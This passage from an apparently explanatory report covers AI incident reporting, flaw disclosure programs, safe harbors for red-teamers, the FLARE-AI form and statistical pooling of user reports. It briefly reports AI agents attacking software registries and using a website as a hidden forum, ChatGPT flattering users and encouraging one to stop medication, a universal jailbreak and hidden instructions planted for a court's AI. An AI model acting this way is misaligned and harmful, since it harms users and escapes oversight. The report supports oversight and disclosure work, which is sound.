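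Defenders of Article 73 can answer that lawmakers did not intend companies to wait until they were certain that their system caused the harm. A reasonable likelihood is enough, the final deadline applies "in any event", and the first report may be incomplete. This answer is convincing when a system misjudges an emergency call, since engineers can rerun the call. It is less convincing when a man stops taking his medication after talking to a chatbot, because he may have had several reasons and may have been ill before he opened the app. An honest investigator could doubt that the chatbot was responsible, and a company that wanted to avoid a report could express the same doubt.

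OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives the objection more weight. The company reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), it did not report a May episode in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers disclosed the episode in September and said that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. The company also did not report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

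OpenAI may have complied with the law. Neither episode clearly caused death, serious injury, a breach of fundamental rights or serious damage, and Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be. But the AI Office could not compare OpenAI's judgment about RubyGems with any other account until the researchers published theirs.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that later incidents may not be. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. One of the two models in the attack was unreleased, and a company could argue that an incident involving only an unreleased model is exempt.

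A second reply to the objection is that a regulator can demand information that a company hasn't volunteered. In October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office had demanded information from both companies about break-ins by their models, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked for more the next month, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The Office was willing to press the companies, but fifteen months after the reporting duty began, it still had to ask for the number of incidents. These incidents had also already made headlines, and an injury to an unknown user would be much less likely to prompt a request.

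Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. For consumer harms, officials could do part of this by comparing users' reports with what the company had filed.

Lawmakers could also let companies file the first report without judging what caused the harm. American drug companies must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days whether or not they think the drug was responsible, and the regulator can consider the cause later. Arnold and Llerena favor a similar change for frontier AI that would have companies report events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous capabilities or expose a failure of safety measures. An equivalent rule for chatbots would cover any credible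 allegation that a user had died or been seriously injured.

Such a rule would produce many reports in which the chatbot had done nothing wrong. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If one in a hundred of them, or a relative, wrote to the company about a serious injury, the AI Office would receive 5,600 reports about one product. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, combined reports for less urgent events, which would reduce the load but remove much of the detail about each case.

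If companies must report only the incidents they are aware of, they can also have a reason not to look for them. Arnold and Llerena make this point about risk assessments, which companies may skip or weaken if a bad result triggers a report. The same applies to messages from users, since a company that hides its reporting form and leaves messages unread learns of fewer injuries. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by treating a company as aware from the day a message reaches any address or form it provides for reports.

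## Disclosure of flaws by outside researchers and users

Incident-reporting laws cover only what a company already knows, and most apply only after someone has been harmed. Outside researchers and users can notice a flaw sooner. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue that AI companies should treat these people as software companies have learned to treat outsiders who find security holes. The paper has 34 authors. In their summary of it, Longpre and Appel list 24 organizations whose staff helped write it, including universities, Google and Microsoft. HackerOne and Bugcrowd also took part. Both are paid to run disclosure programs for other companies and would gain business if developers adopted the proposals.

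### What company testers miss

A company's own testers have the deepest access to its products, but there are few of them. In a talk called *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) estimated that general-purpose AI systems had reached about a billion people, and doubted that any company's testers could speak all of those people's languages fluently. Outsiders also include people from professions that a test team may lack. For example, a psychiatrist might recognize sooner than an engineer that a chatbot is reinforcing a user's delusion.

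The history of GPT-4o only partly supports this argument. OpenAI's staff had noticed the flaw in the April 2025 update before its release, so the company would have learned little from an outside report. But such a report would have created a record of the warning outside the company's control.

AI systems with similar training data or architectures can also share a weakness, as Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). For example, another company that trained on user ratings, as OpenAI did, could have had the same problem with flattery and learned of it only from the news.

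Reports of flaws rarely reach every organization that needs them. Longpre said that people who find a flaw tend to email one company, post it on social media before someone else does, or keep it to themselves because they don't know where to send it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organizations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

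Even experts who report a flaw may get no substantive reply. In October 2025, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The company may have acted without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

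### Where the software model fits badly

In software security, someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the vendor privately. The vendor has a limited time to fix it, often a few months, before the finder may publish. This arrangement avoids showing attackers how to exploit the flaw in the meantime, while giving the vendor a reason to hurry. CERT/CC has coordinated such disclosures since 1988 and can alert every affected vendor, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

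A chatbot's flaws can be hard to confirm because its answers vary from run to run. A company that receives a report may try the prompt, see a good answer and close the case.

Flaws in AI models also often have no patch. A tendency to agree with users can be present throughout a model, and reducing it may take months of training. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both could be right about different flaws, since a filter can probably detect a request for a nerve agent more easily than a user who is slowly losing touch with reality.

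Finally, a flaw may cause harm even when no attacker exploits it. Nobody was exploiting ChatGPT in the Utah case, so two months of secrecy would not have protected the son, while publicity might have warned other families.

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, treats security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws differently in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026. It generally tells the developer first about security vulnerabilities, which include universal jailbreaks. For systems already in public use, it generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless the developer is making a good-faith effort at a fix and both sides agree to wait longer. For behavioral flaws, such as sycophancy or harm to mental health, it decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make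 it in time, and whether publicity would help consumers choose safer products.

This division is sensible, but an outsider may not know whether a specific fix exists. In April 2025, for example, a tester might have thought ChatGPT's flattery was an unsolved scientific problem, even though OpenAI could undo the worst of it within days.

### What a flaw report contains

The paper's first proposal is a standard flaw report, a form with the details an engineer needs to find and repeat a problem. The reporter identifies the system and gives the time of the event, which helps the developer match the report to its logs and to the version then running. The reporter then describes the flaw, lists the steps to reproduce it, and names the policy that the behavior violates so the developer can check that claim against its own rules. Tags describing the problem help the recipient decide what to fix first.

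Some fields are optional, and software fills in others when the reporter submits the form. The useful questions also depend on the case. A recipient needs to know about injuries if harm has already occurred, and about an attacker's methods and access if someone could exploit the flaw.

For flaws in a model's outputs, the report should also include the frequency measure that Longpre and Appel recommend. Suppose a researcher writes 50 messages in which a user with paranoid beliefs asks about stopping medication, and the chatbot encourages stopping in six replies. The observed rate is 12 percent, but with so few trials, the true rate for such messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 24 percent. The researcher should also explain how she chose the messages, because 50 leading questions will probably produce a higher rate than 50 typical ones.

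A low rate of dangerous replies can still matter. If a dangerous reply appears in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind, a researcher who runs 50 of them has about a 95 percent chance of seeing none, but a million of them would produce about 1,000.

A fixed threshold for how often a flaw must occur can exclude serious flaws. In OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, an attack in which a third party's text hijacks a user's AI agent must work at least 50 percent of the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI does not apply that threshold to every kind of report, and it would make little sense for medical advice, where a failure rate far below 50 percent could injure many people.

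### Disclosure programs and safe harbor

The second proposal is for every developer to run a disclosure program for flaws of all kinds. Outsiders could report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduced and fixed the flaw, both of which are hard to do through an ordinary email address. The company would publish the program's scope and its rules for testers, and could pay for useful reports. Longpre said that Google alone had paid $12 million in the previous year to people who found problems in its software, but that outsiders who found other kinds of AI flaws could expect almost no payment.

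The program would also include a safe harbor, a promise to protect good-faith testers. Longpre and Appel want companies not to take legal action against a tester unless there is evidence that the tester broke the rules. According to Stanford HAI, those rules are to do no harm to users, protect privacy and report responsibly. It adds that testers also need protection from account bans.

Without such a promise, careful testing can break a company's terms. Many developers prohibit automated data collection, which a tester would need to run 1,000 conversations. Testing for harmful answers also requires asking for them. If a parent imitated her son's messages to see whether ChatGPT would repeat its advice, an automated filter could flag her for breaking the rules, and a ban might cut off her access to the evidence.

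*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* examined seven leading AI companies and found that none fully protected outside research, according to Stanford HAI.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt. It covers probing a model's behavior, looking for unintended outputs and trying to get past safety measures. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer and one of the 34 authors, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on a US Justice Department policy that gave security researchers more legal freedom.

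Companies on HackerOne can promise not to sue people who test their AI systems in good faith. According to HackerOne, a company should not decide alone whether a test was in good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection afterward. New programs get an older version of the promise, for conventional security research, by default, but each company must choose to switch on the AI version. Adopting the promise does not change the program's scope, so a company can agree not to sue people who test for jailbreaks and still refuse to consider what they find.

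The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models contains a similar commitment. Companies that follow it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who respect certain limits, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. They also agree not to delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories, and xAI signed the chapter that contains this commitment.

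The commitment appears in a passage about evaluators who receive free access from companies under published selection criteria, so it may not cover someone who runs tests from an ordinary account. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, has asked for robust safe harbor provisions in later versions.

### What the programs accept

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers more than security vulnerabilities but excludes jailbreaks. The company may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The Utah complaint might meet the first condition, but only OpenAI had the facts needed to judge whether it met the second.

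OpenAI and Anthropic also run separate bounty programs for jailbreaks that help people make biological or similar weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that researchers must first be admitted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need consent to discuss jailbreaks outside the program, even resolved ones. It is unclear whether participants can warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If they can't, the agreement blocks the sharing that makes outside reports most valuable.

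Secrecy about a method for eliciting weapons advice is easy to defend while the method works, but harder once the company has fixed the problem. At that point, a general description of the flaw and how long the repair took would help the public and give attackers little.

Anthropic has a more open program for reporting jailbreaks that make Claude Fable 5 assist with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and they may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to pressure after the US government reportedly forced the company to suspend access to the model. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have.

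Researchers have some leverage over companies that refuse to offer a safe harbor. Transluce may withhold advance notice of a flaw from such a developer, which could then learn of it at the same time as its customers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, reviewed ten state bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none offered a safe harbor, even for authorized security work that only uses an advanced AI model as a tool.

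### The Disclosure Coordination Center

A safe harbor protects the person who reports a flaw but does not get the report to other companies. The paper's third proposal, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would pass each report to the developers concerned and, where relevant, to suppliers of training data, websites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the length of the delay and consider requests to extend it.

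Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes four companies' chatbots give instructions for an overdose. She sends one report, and the Center alerts all four companies and sets a 45-day delay before publication. Three block the phrase within a month, and the fourth asks for more time. The Center must then choose between exposing the fourth company's users to a known method and leaving the public uninformed because one company was slow. Software coordinators face the same choice, but it could arise more often with AI because many products run on other companies' models.

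The Center would have no power to order a repair, so its leverage would come mainly from the deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a company's record of its model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that fears this may prefer not to acknowledge a report at all. The Center could weaken that incentive by holding a dated copy of the report, because the company would then gain less by staying silent.

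Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse that would also grade the severity of each jailbreak by a common standard. Developers now grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished criteria, and have a commercial reason to grade them low. The clearinghouse would publish how long each company took to fix its flaws. It would also pay bounties with the developers' money, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them.

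Collecting unrepaired flaws in one place would also give attackers a strong reason to break in. The Center could reduce this risk by deleting technical details once companies had received them, but it would then have less evidence if a company later disputed the report.

No organization appears to have taken on the whole role by early December 2026. *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in August the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, presented SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents.

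### Twelve forms and a new one

Some of the same researchers later built FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting form, and released a working demonstration on July 1, 2026. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems run by developers, security organizations and public incident databases.

| Feature | Result among the 12 systems |
|---|---|
| Anonymous reports allowed | 3 |
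| A route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Coordination with other organizations | 8 |
| Guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 |
| Fewest fields on a form | 7 (OpenAI's security bounty) |
| Most fields on a form | 53 (MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI) |

The totals make the situation look better than it was for someone like the Utah woman. Three of the four developer forms in the survey were for vulnerabilities. The features that protect a reporter's independence were on these forms, which would not have taken her complaint. The only developer form for safety incidents, OpenAI's *Report Content*, offered no anonymity, no coordination with other organizations and no route to publication.

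Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. The researchers wanted it to be short, while the companies and coordinators that would receive the reports wanted more detail. The team settled on six required fields and up to 30 in all, and the form shows only the questions relevant to each case.

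The consultation led to other changes. Reporters can select "unknown" if they cannot identify the model. They rate severity separately for the individual and for society, because several researchers pointed out that sycophancy that looks minor in one conversation can be severe across millions.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
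- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which questions follow. The software sorts the report, so people do not need to know the difference between a hazard and a vulnerability.

The finished report is a file with labeled fields that other organizations' software can read and sort. FLARE-AI uses the reporter's answers to suggest recipients, such as the developer, a security coordinator and an incident database, and the reporter chooses which ones receive the report. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing on its servers.

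### The Utah complaint as a flaw report

The table shows what the Utah woman could have entered in March 2025 if the form had existed. It lists all six required fields first, then some of the optional ones.

| Field | Possible entry | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Mother of the user | Contact details, which are optional |
| System | ChatGPT, version unknown | The model's name and version |
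| Classification | Harm has occurred; no attacker | Evidence that the chatbot contributed |
| Description | ChatGPT is advising my son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him his parents are dangerous | The chatbot's exact words |
| Impact | Psychological harm, possible physical harm | Whether he stopped the medication |
| Time | March 2025 | The day and hour |
| Location | Utah, United States | Nothing more |
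| Session identifier | Unknown | A link to the conversation |
| Steps to reproduce | Unknown | The messages before the advice |
| Frequency | Not measured | Repeated tests by a researcher |
| Severity | High for the individual, unknown for society | Similar reports from others |
| Evidence | None attached | A copy of the conversation |

She could have completed all six required fields with little more than she told the FTC, so the form would have accepted a report as hard to check as her original complaint. The form's advantage is its optional fields, which could have prompted her to copy the conversation while she still had access to her son's computer. Copying it would have raised the question of his consent, which the form cannot resolve.

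Even the opening questions require judgment. A mother watching her son's breakdown would probably answer that harm had occurred, though a doctor might not be sure that ChatGPT had caused any of it. The mother might be unsure whether someone with bad intent could use a chatbot's tendency to agree with delusions. If she answered yes, she would see questions about attackers that had nothing to do with her son.

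OpenAI would be the obvious recipient, and an incident database could take a copy. If none of the recipients kept the report and she lost her file, no record would remain. None of these organizations would have promised her a reply that day.

### Evidence that is illegal to hold

People who report a chatbot's harmful answer should normally save it as evidence, but saving child sexual abuse material may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues describe these as strict-liability cases, in which a good motive may be no defense. A parent who takes a screenshot of an AI-generated sexual image of a child, or a researcher who attaches one to a report, could break the law by possessing or sending it. The organization that receives the report could also break the law.

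Few reporting systems prepare people for this. On FLARE-AI, answering "yes" to the third opening question stops the normal report and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact, usually the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Because a reporter might answer that question wrongly, the warning also appears later for anyone who selects a related category, such as harm to children.

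Child safety experts had suggested two separate reports. The authorities would receive the prompts and images, and FLARE-AI would receive a report that identified the model and the type of problem without any illegal material or detailed description. The team chose to block the reports entirely. This is safer for reporters and recipients, but FLARE-AI cannot help show that several people have had the same problem with one model. A report limited to a few fixed choices could preserve that information, if lawyers in each country agreed that it was safe to send.

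Outside researchers also can't use the frequency measure for image generators that produce abuse material. Repeating a test 1,000 times, as a researcher can when asking a chatbot for medical advice, could mean committing the offense repeatedly. Developers and authorities with legal permission would have to do this testing, so outsiders can contribute less to judging these flaws than almost any others.

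### Early adoption

At its release, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu and colleagues. For other recipients, it produced a file and a list of suggested addresses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that did not commit them to reading the reports.

The best-documented connection is to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can enter VINCE, the center's existing platform for coordinating repairs. Staff review each report and contact the affected companies if it seems justified. They can also publish a notice and give the flaw a number in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities. The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would do much of the same work. But Longpre and colleagues classify CERT/CC's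 own form as a vulnerability form, so its staff may be less able to help with harmful advice that involves no attack.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called FLARE-AI an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part. There appears to be no public count of the reports it has carried or of the flaws companies have fixed as a result. Its designers list its effects on reporting rates and triage speed as questions for future research. A single form could increase the number of useful reports, or it could send the same vague reports to more organizations.

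FLARE-AI also does not format reports for any particular regulator. A user who wants the EU's AI Office to act must still file a separate complaint, and a company cannot use the form to meet its legal duty to report a serious incident. Some organizations that receive FLARE-AI reports could forward them to authorities, but the reporter would have to rely on those organizations to do so.

The 49 experts who tested the design were mostly unlike the Utah woman. They came from universities, AI companies, security organizations, incident databases and similar bodies, mainly in North America and Europe. The team added plain-language labels and definitions for ordinary users, but has reported no trial with people harmed by a chatbot or with their relatives. Such a trial could show whether frightened parents finish the form and think to save the conversation before closing it.

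## Pooling users' reports to find patterns

The Utah woman's complaint could not establish that ChatGPT had told her son to stop his medication. Suppose instead that 200 people who had never met had complained in the same month that it gave their relatives the same advice. Any one of them could have misread or invented a chat, but it is much less likely that all of them did so in the same way at the same time. An official who read the complaints together would have had good reason to test the chatbot before seeing any transcripts.

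*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes channels where people affected by a particular AI system, including relatives of its users, report specific experiences with it. Whoever runs the channel combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and decides what kind of pattern will lead to action. A developer might then return to an earlier version of its model, while a nonprofit might gather evidence for a lawsuit. Bug bounties usually handle reports one at a time, but a pooled channel can also use reports that are too weak to act on individually.

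The operator could be the developer, an organization that uses the product (such as a hospital) or an outsider. An outsider usually lacks the developer's records and has to keep raising money. Many outside audits depend on foundation grants, and some stop. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking couriers' pay, no longer exists.

Pooled reports have had some success with other kinds of software. FairFare collects pay data from rideshare drivers, and its statistics helped drivers organize and led to legislation. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers used a Mozilla browser extension to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. Their reports showed that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

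Dai and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update so quickly because likes and reposts on X made it easy to see that a great many users objected. At around the same time, Reddit users were describing severe mental health crises involving "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. Many of these crises had already lasted for weeks, but each post read as one person's story, and no comparable response followed. This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI could undo an update in days but had no such remedy for delusions that had built up over many conversations. OpenAI's staff also already knew about the flattery, so they probably learned from the posts on X mainly how many people minded it.

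### Databases built from the news

The best-known public collections of AI incidents cover every kind of AI system and depend heavily on the press. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but the form has fields for a source's web address, author and publication date. Someone submitting the Utah complaint would have had no address to enter until Gizmodo published it.

An editor then decides whether the source describes a new event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to check that someone suffered harm or came close to it, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record what the source alleges, using words such as "reportedly" where needed, but do not rule on whether every allegation is true. If ten newspapers cover one event, the editors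 attach all ten articles to one entry so that the event is counted only once.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than 750 incidents. By the end of July 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1,618. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes the 148 entries added from May through July 2026 and warns against treating clusters among them as measures of how often harm occurs. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press. Only 11 fall into the group that covers delusions, self-harm, dangerous advice and violence involving chatbots. One of these concerns a California man who attempted suicide on March 28, 2025, after GPT-4o had allegedly reinforced his delusions. The entry appeared at least 13 months later.

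AIAAIC, an independent collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, also draws mainly on published accounts. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically and labels its summaries as AI-generated. The table's details about the forms come from the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
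|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries? | The public submits sources; editors write entries | The public suggests cases; contributors write entries | Software gathers news articles; the public can also use a form |
| Who checks them? | Editors | Contributors and editors | Mostly software |
| Anonymous reports? | Yes | No | No |
| Fields on the form | 19, of which 7 required | 10, of which 9 required | 29, of which 7 required |
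| Approximate size | 1,618 incident numbers by July 2026 | More than 1,000 entries | Thousands of entries |

The collections overlap, so adding up their totals would count some cases more than once. For example, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database both list a case in which lawyers in Brazil hid instructions to a court's AI system in a legal document.

These databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm have occurred, and a journalist or regulator can search them for precedents. They are much less useful for finding a defect that no reporter has written about. The AI Incident Database publishes charts of which publications supply its reports and how long each incident took to surface. These charts help readers see the bias but don't remove it.

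### A test that can run after every report

An operator who receives reports directly from users can look for patterns as the reports arrive. An ordinary statistical test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if she runs it once, but if she repeats it after every new report, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain. A sequential test accounts for this repetition, so she can check as often as she likes. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts such tests to find groups that a system harms more than others.

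In a hypothetical example of the simplest version, minors make up 8 percent of a chatbot's users. If the chatbot harms minors and adults equally often, and both groups are equally likely to report harm, about 8 percent of harm reports should come from minors. The operator wants to know whether minors' share of reports is really 16 percent.

She keeps a score that starts at 1. A report from a minor is twice as likely if the true share is 16 percent as if it is 8 percent, so each one multiplies the score by 2. A report from anyone else is slightly less likely (84 percent against 92 percent), so each one multiplies the score by 0.84/0.92, or about 0.913. She raises a flag when the score reaches 20.

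| Reports so far | From minors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 28 | 7 | 18.9 |
| 29 | 7 | 17.3 |
| 30 | 8 | 34.6 |

The thirtieth report triggers the flag. If that report had come from an adult, the score would have been about 15.8, and she would have kept waiting.

The threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 5 percent because the score doesn't tend to rise when the true share is 8 percent. On average, each report then multiplies it by 0.08 × 2 + 0.92 × (0.84/0.92) = 0.16 + 0.84 = 1. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays a fair game and can never go into debt. If he had more than one chance in 20 of ever reaching $20, he could make a profit on average by stopping there, but no stopping rule can make such a game profitable on average. His chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in 20, however long he plays, a result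 known as Ville's inequality.

Watching several groups at once makes a false alarm more likely. An operator who follows ten groups can hold the total risk at 5 percent by raising the threshold for each group to 200. In the example, if minors actually file 16 percent of reports, this would lengthen the typical wait from roughly 90 to roughly 150 reports.

The 5 percent limit applies only to false alarms caused by chance. Suppose the chatbot harms minors and adults equally often, but minors are twice as likely to report it. For every 92 reports from adults, there would then be 16 from minors instead of 8, or nearly 15 percent of the total. The score would typically reach 20 after about 120 reports. The operator would be right that minors file more than 8 percent of reports, but she could wrongly conclude that the chatbot is more dangerous to them.

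Dai and colleagues deal with this by having the operator state how uneven reporting could plausibly be. If a group files 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and she is confident that it over-reports by no more than 25 percent compared with everyone else, then its members are harmed at least 1.4 times as often as the average user (1.75 divided by 1.25). In the example, to allow for minors reporting twice as readily, she would raise a flag only if their share of reports were clearly above 15 percent. She cannot determine from the reports how large an allowance to make, so she would need a survey or other outside evidence.

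### Old vaccine reports and simulated mortgage complaints

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on a case with a known answer. In early 2021, doctors described myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in patients who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Later research established that young men faced the greatest risk. The researchers ran their tests on the myocarditis reports in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, in the order the reports had arrived. Every version of the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports, which corresponded to dates from February 22 to April 20, 2021.

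This is a good result for so few reports, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also had government figures on who had received the vaccine, although they had to estimate the number of young men from separate totals for age and sex. The version of the test that flagged the side effect soonest has only an approximate limit on false alarms.

A second trial used data on 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019. None of them had complained to a pooled channel, so the researchers simulated complaints under different assumptions about who would complain. They then checked the lenders' records to see whether each flagged group really had a higher rate of refusals among applicants with healthy levels of debt, and usually it did. But when they assumed that people in financial trouble complained most, one setting of the quickest test flagged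 groups whose rate of such refusals was only about 5 percent above average.

With the version of the test that the researchers found most effective and the most favorable pattern of complaints, a setting that required stronger evidence raised the average wait from 638 complaints to more than 16,000. A popular chatbot might attract that many reports about one kind of harm, but a small companion app probably would not.

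### Feedback from doctors and posts on Reddit

Reports about AI products are messier than the data from either trial. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied software that writes up doctors' appointments at a large US hospital system. Doctors could comment on each note inside the app. They used the software in 50,123 appointments and left 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred appointments. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one left 151.

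The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety. The largest remaining group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. The next largest, with 67, concerned sleep medicine and seems to have come from a single sleep specialist who commented often. The size of a group therefore did not distinguish a plausible danger to patients from one person's habits. The researchers tried a simple correction for heavy reporters, but it did not work. They also warn against taking a lack of reports as reassurance, because a doctor can correct an error without reporting it.

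Social media posts are not written as reports, but they may reveal a change earlier. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers then replayed the posts through a sequential monitor, which would have flagged the growth in therapy posts as early as October 29, 2024, about five months before the Utah complaint.

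Some hindsight helped here too, because the researchers chose to track therapy. Versions of the monitor that used categories learned from the forum's first few months never raised an alarm. Another version would have raised one at about the same time over users' gratitude toward ChatGPT, which few people would have thought worth investigating. More talk of therapy also doesn't necessarily mean more harm, and about a fifth of the therapy posts described a benefit. The October alarm would have given OpenAI or a regulator a reason to test how GPT-4o treated vulnerable users, but they could not have used it to predict the results.

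### What public reports have caught and missed elsewhere

Regulators have collected reports about medicines, cars and other products for decades. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare 11 reporting systems in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* and argue that AI needs one too. The record in other industries partly supports their argument, because pooled reports have exposed some serious defects but missed others for years.

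Reports work best when a harm is rare and distinctive. The US licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in August 1998. By the following July, VAERS had received 15 reports of infants with a rare bowel obstruction, and health officials recommended suspending the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Reports also helped expose a rare cancer linked to breast implants. In July 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 573 cases worldwide and attributed 481 of them to implants made by Allergan, which then recalled its textured models.

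Pooling reports also makes similar equipment failures easier to notice. In 2020, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry after 11 complaints about failing Tesla touchscreens, and Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars the next year. Owners reported on SaferProducts.gov, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's public reporting site, that their Samsung washing machines had shaken themselves apart. Samsung, which had also received hundreds of reports directly, recalled about 2.8 million machines in November 2016.

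The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sends complaints to companies and expects them to respond. By pooling the responses, it found that the three largest credit bureaus had given relief in under 2 percent of one class of complaints in 2021, down from nearly 25 percent in 2019. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that grew out of the complaint database, and blame its focus on resolving complaints one at a time. That may be too harsh, since the CFPB sued Experian, one of the three, in January 2025 over its handling of disputes, though the agency also had its own examiners' findings.

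The failures have several causes. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are so common among older patients that individual reports did not stand out. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, five years after launching it, because a clinical trial had revealed the danger. Surgeons had used power morcellators, which cut up tissue inside the body, since the 1990s, but the FDA received no report of one spreading a hidden cancer until December 2013, when a patient's case was becoming public.

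In other cases an agency had reports but did not act on them or could not share them. In 2007, NHTSA staff considered investigating airbag failures in General Motors cars but decided there was no clear trend. The cause was a faulty ignition switch, and GM's compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had reports of infant deaths in Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play sleeper, but federal law limits what it can disclose about a named product. Fisher-Price recalled the sleeper in April 2019, days after the magazine Consumer Reports linked it to at least 32 deaths.

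Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers had not requested, but complaints to the CFPB did not expose the practice. Los Angeles Times reporters revealed the sales pressure behind it in 2013, and the bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorized. Many of the affected customers could not complain because they did not know the accounts existed.

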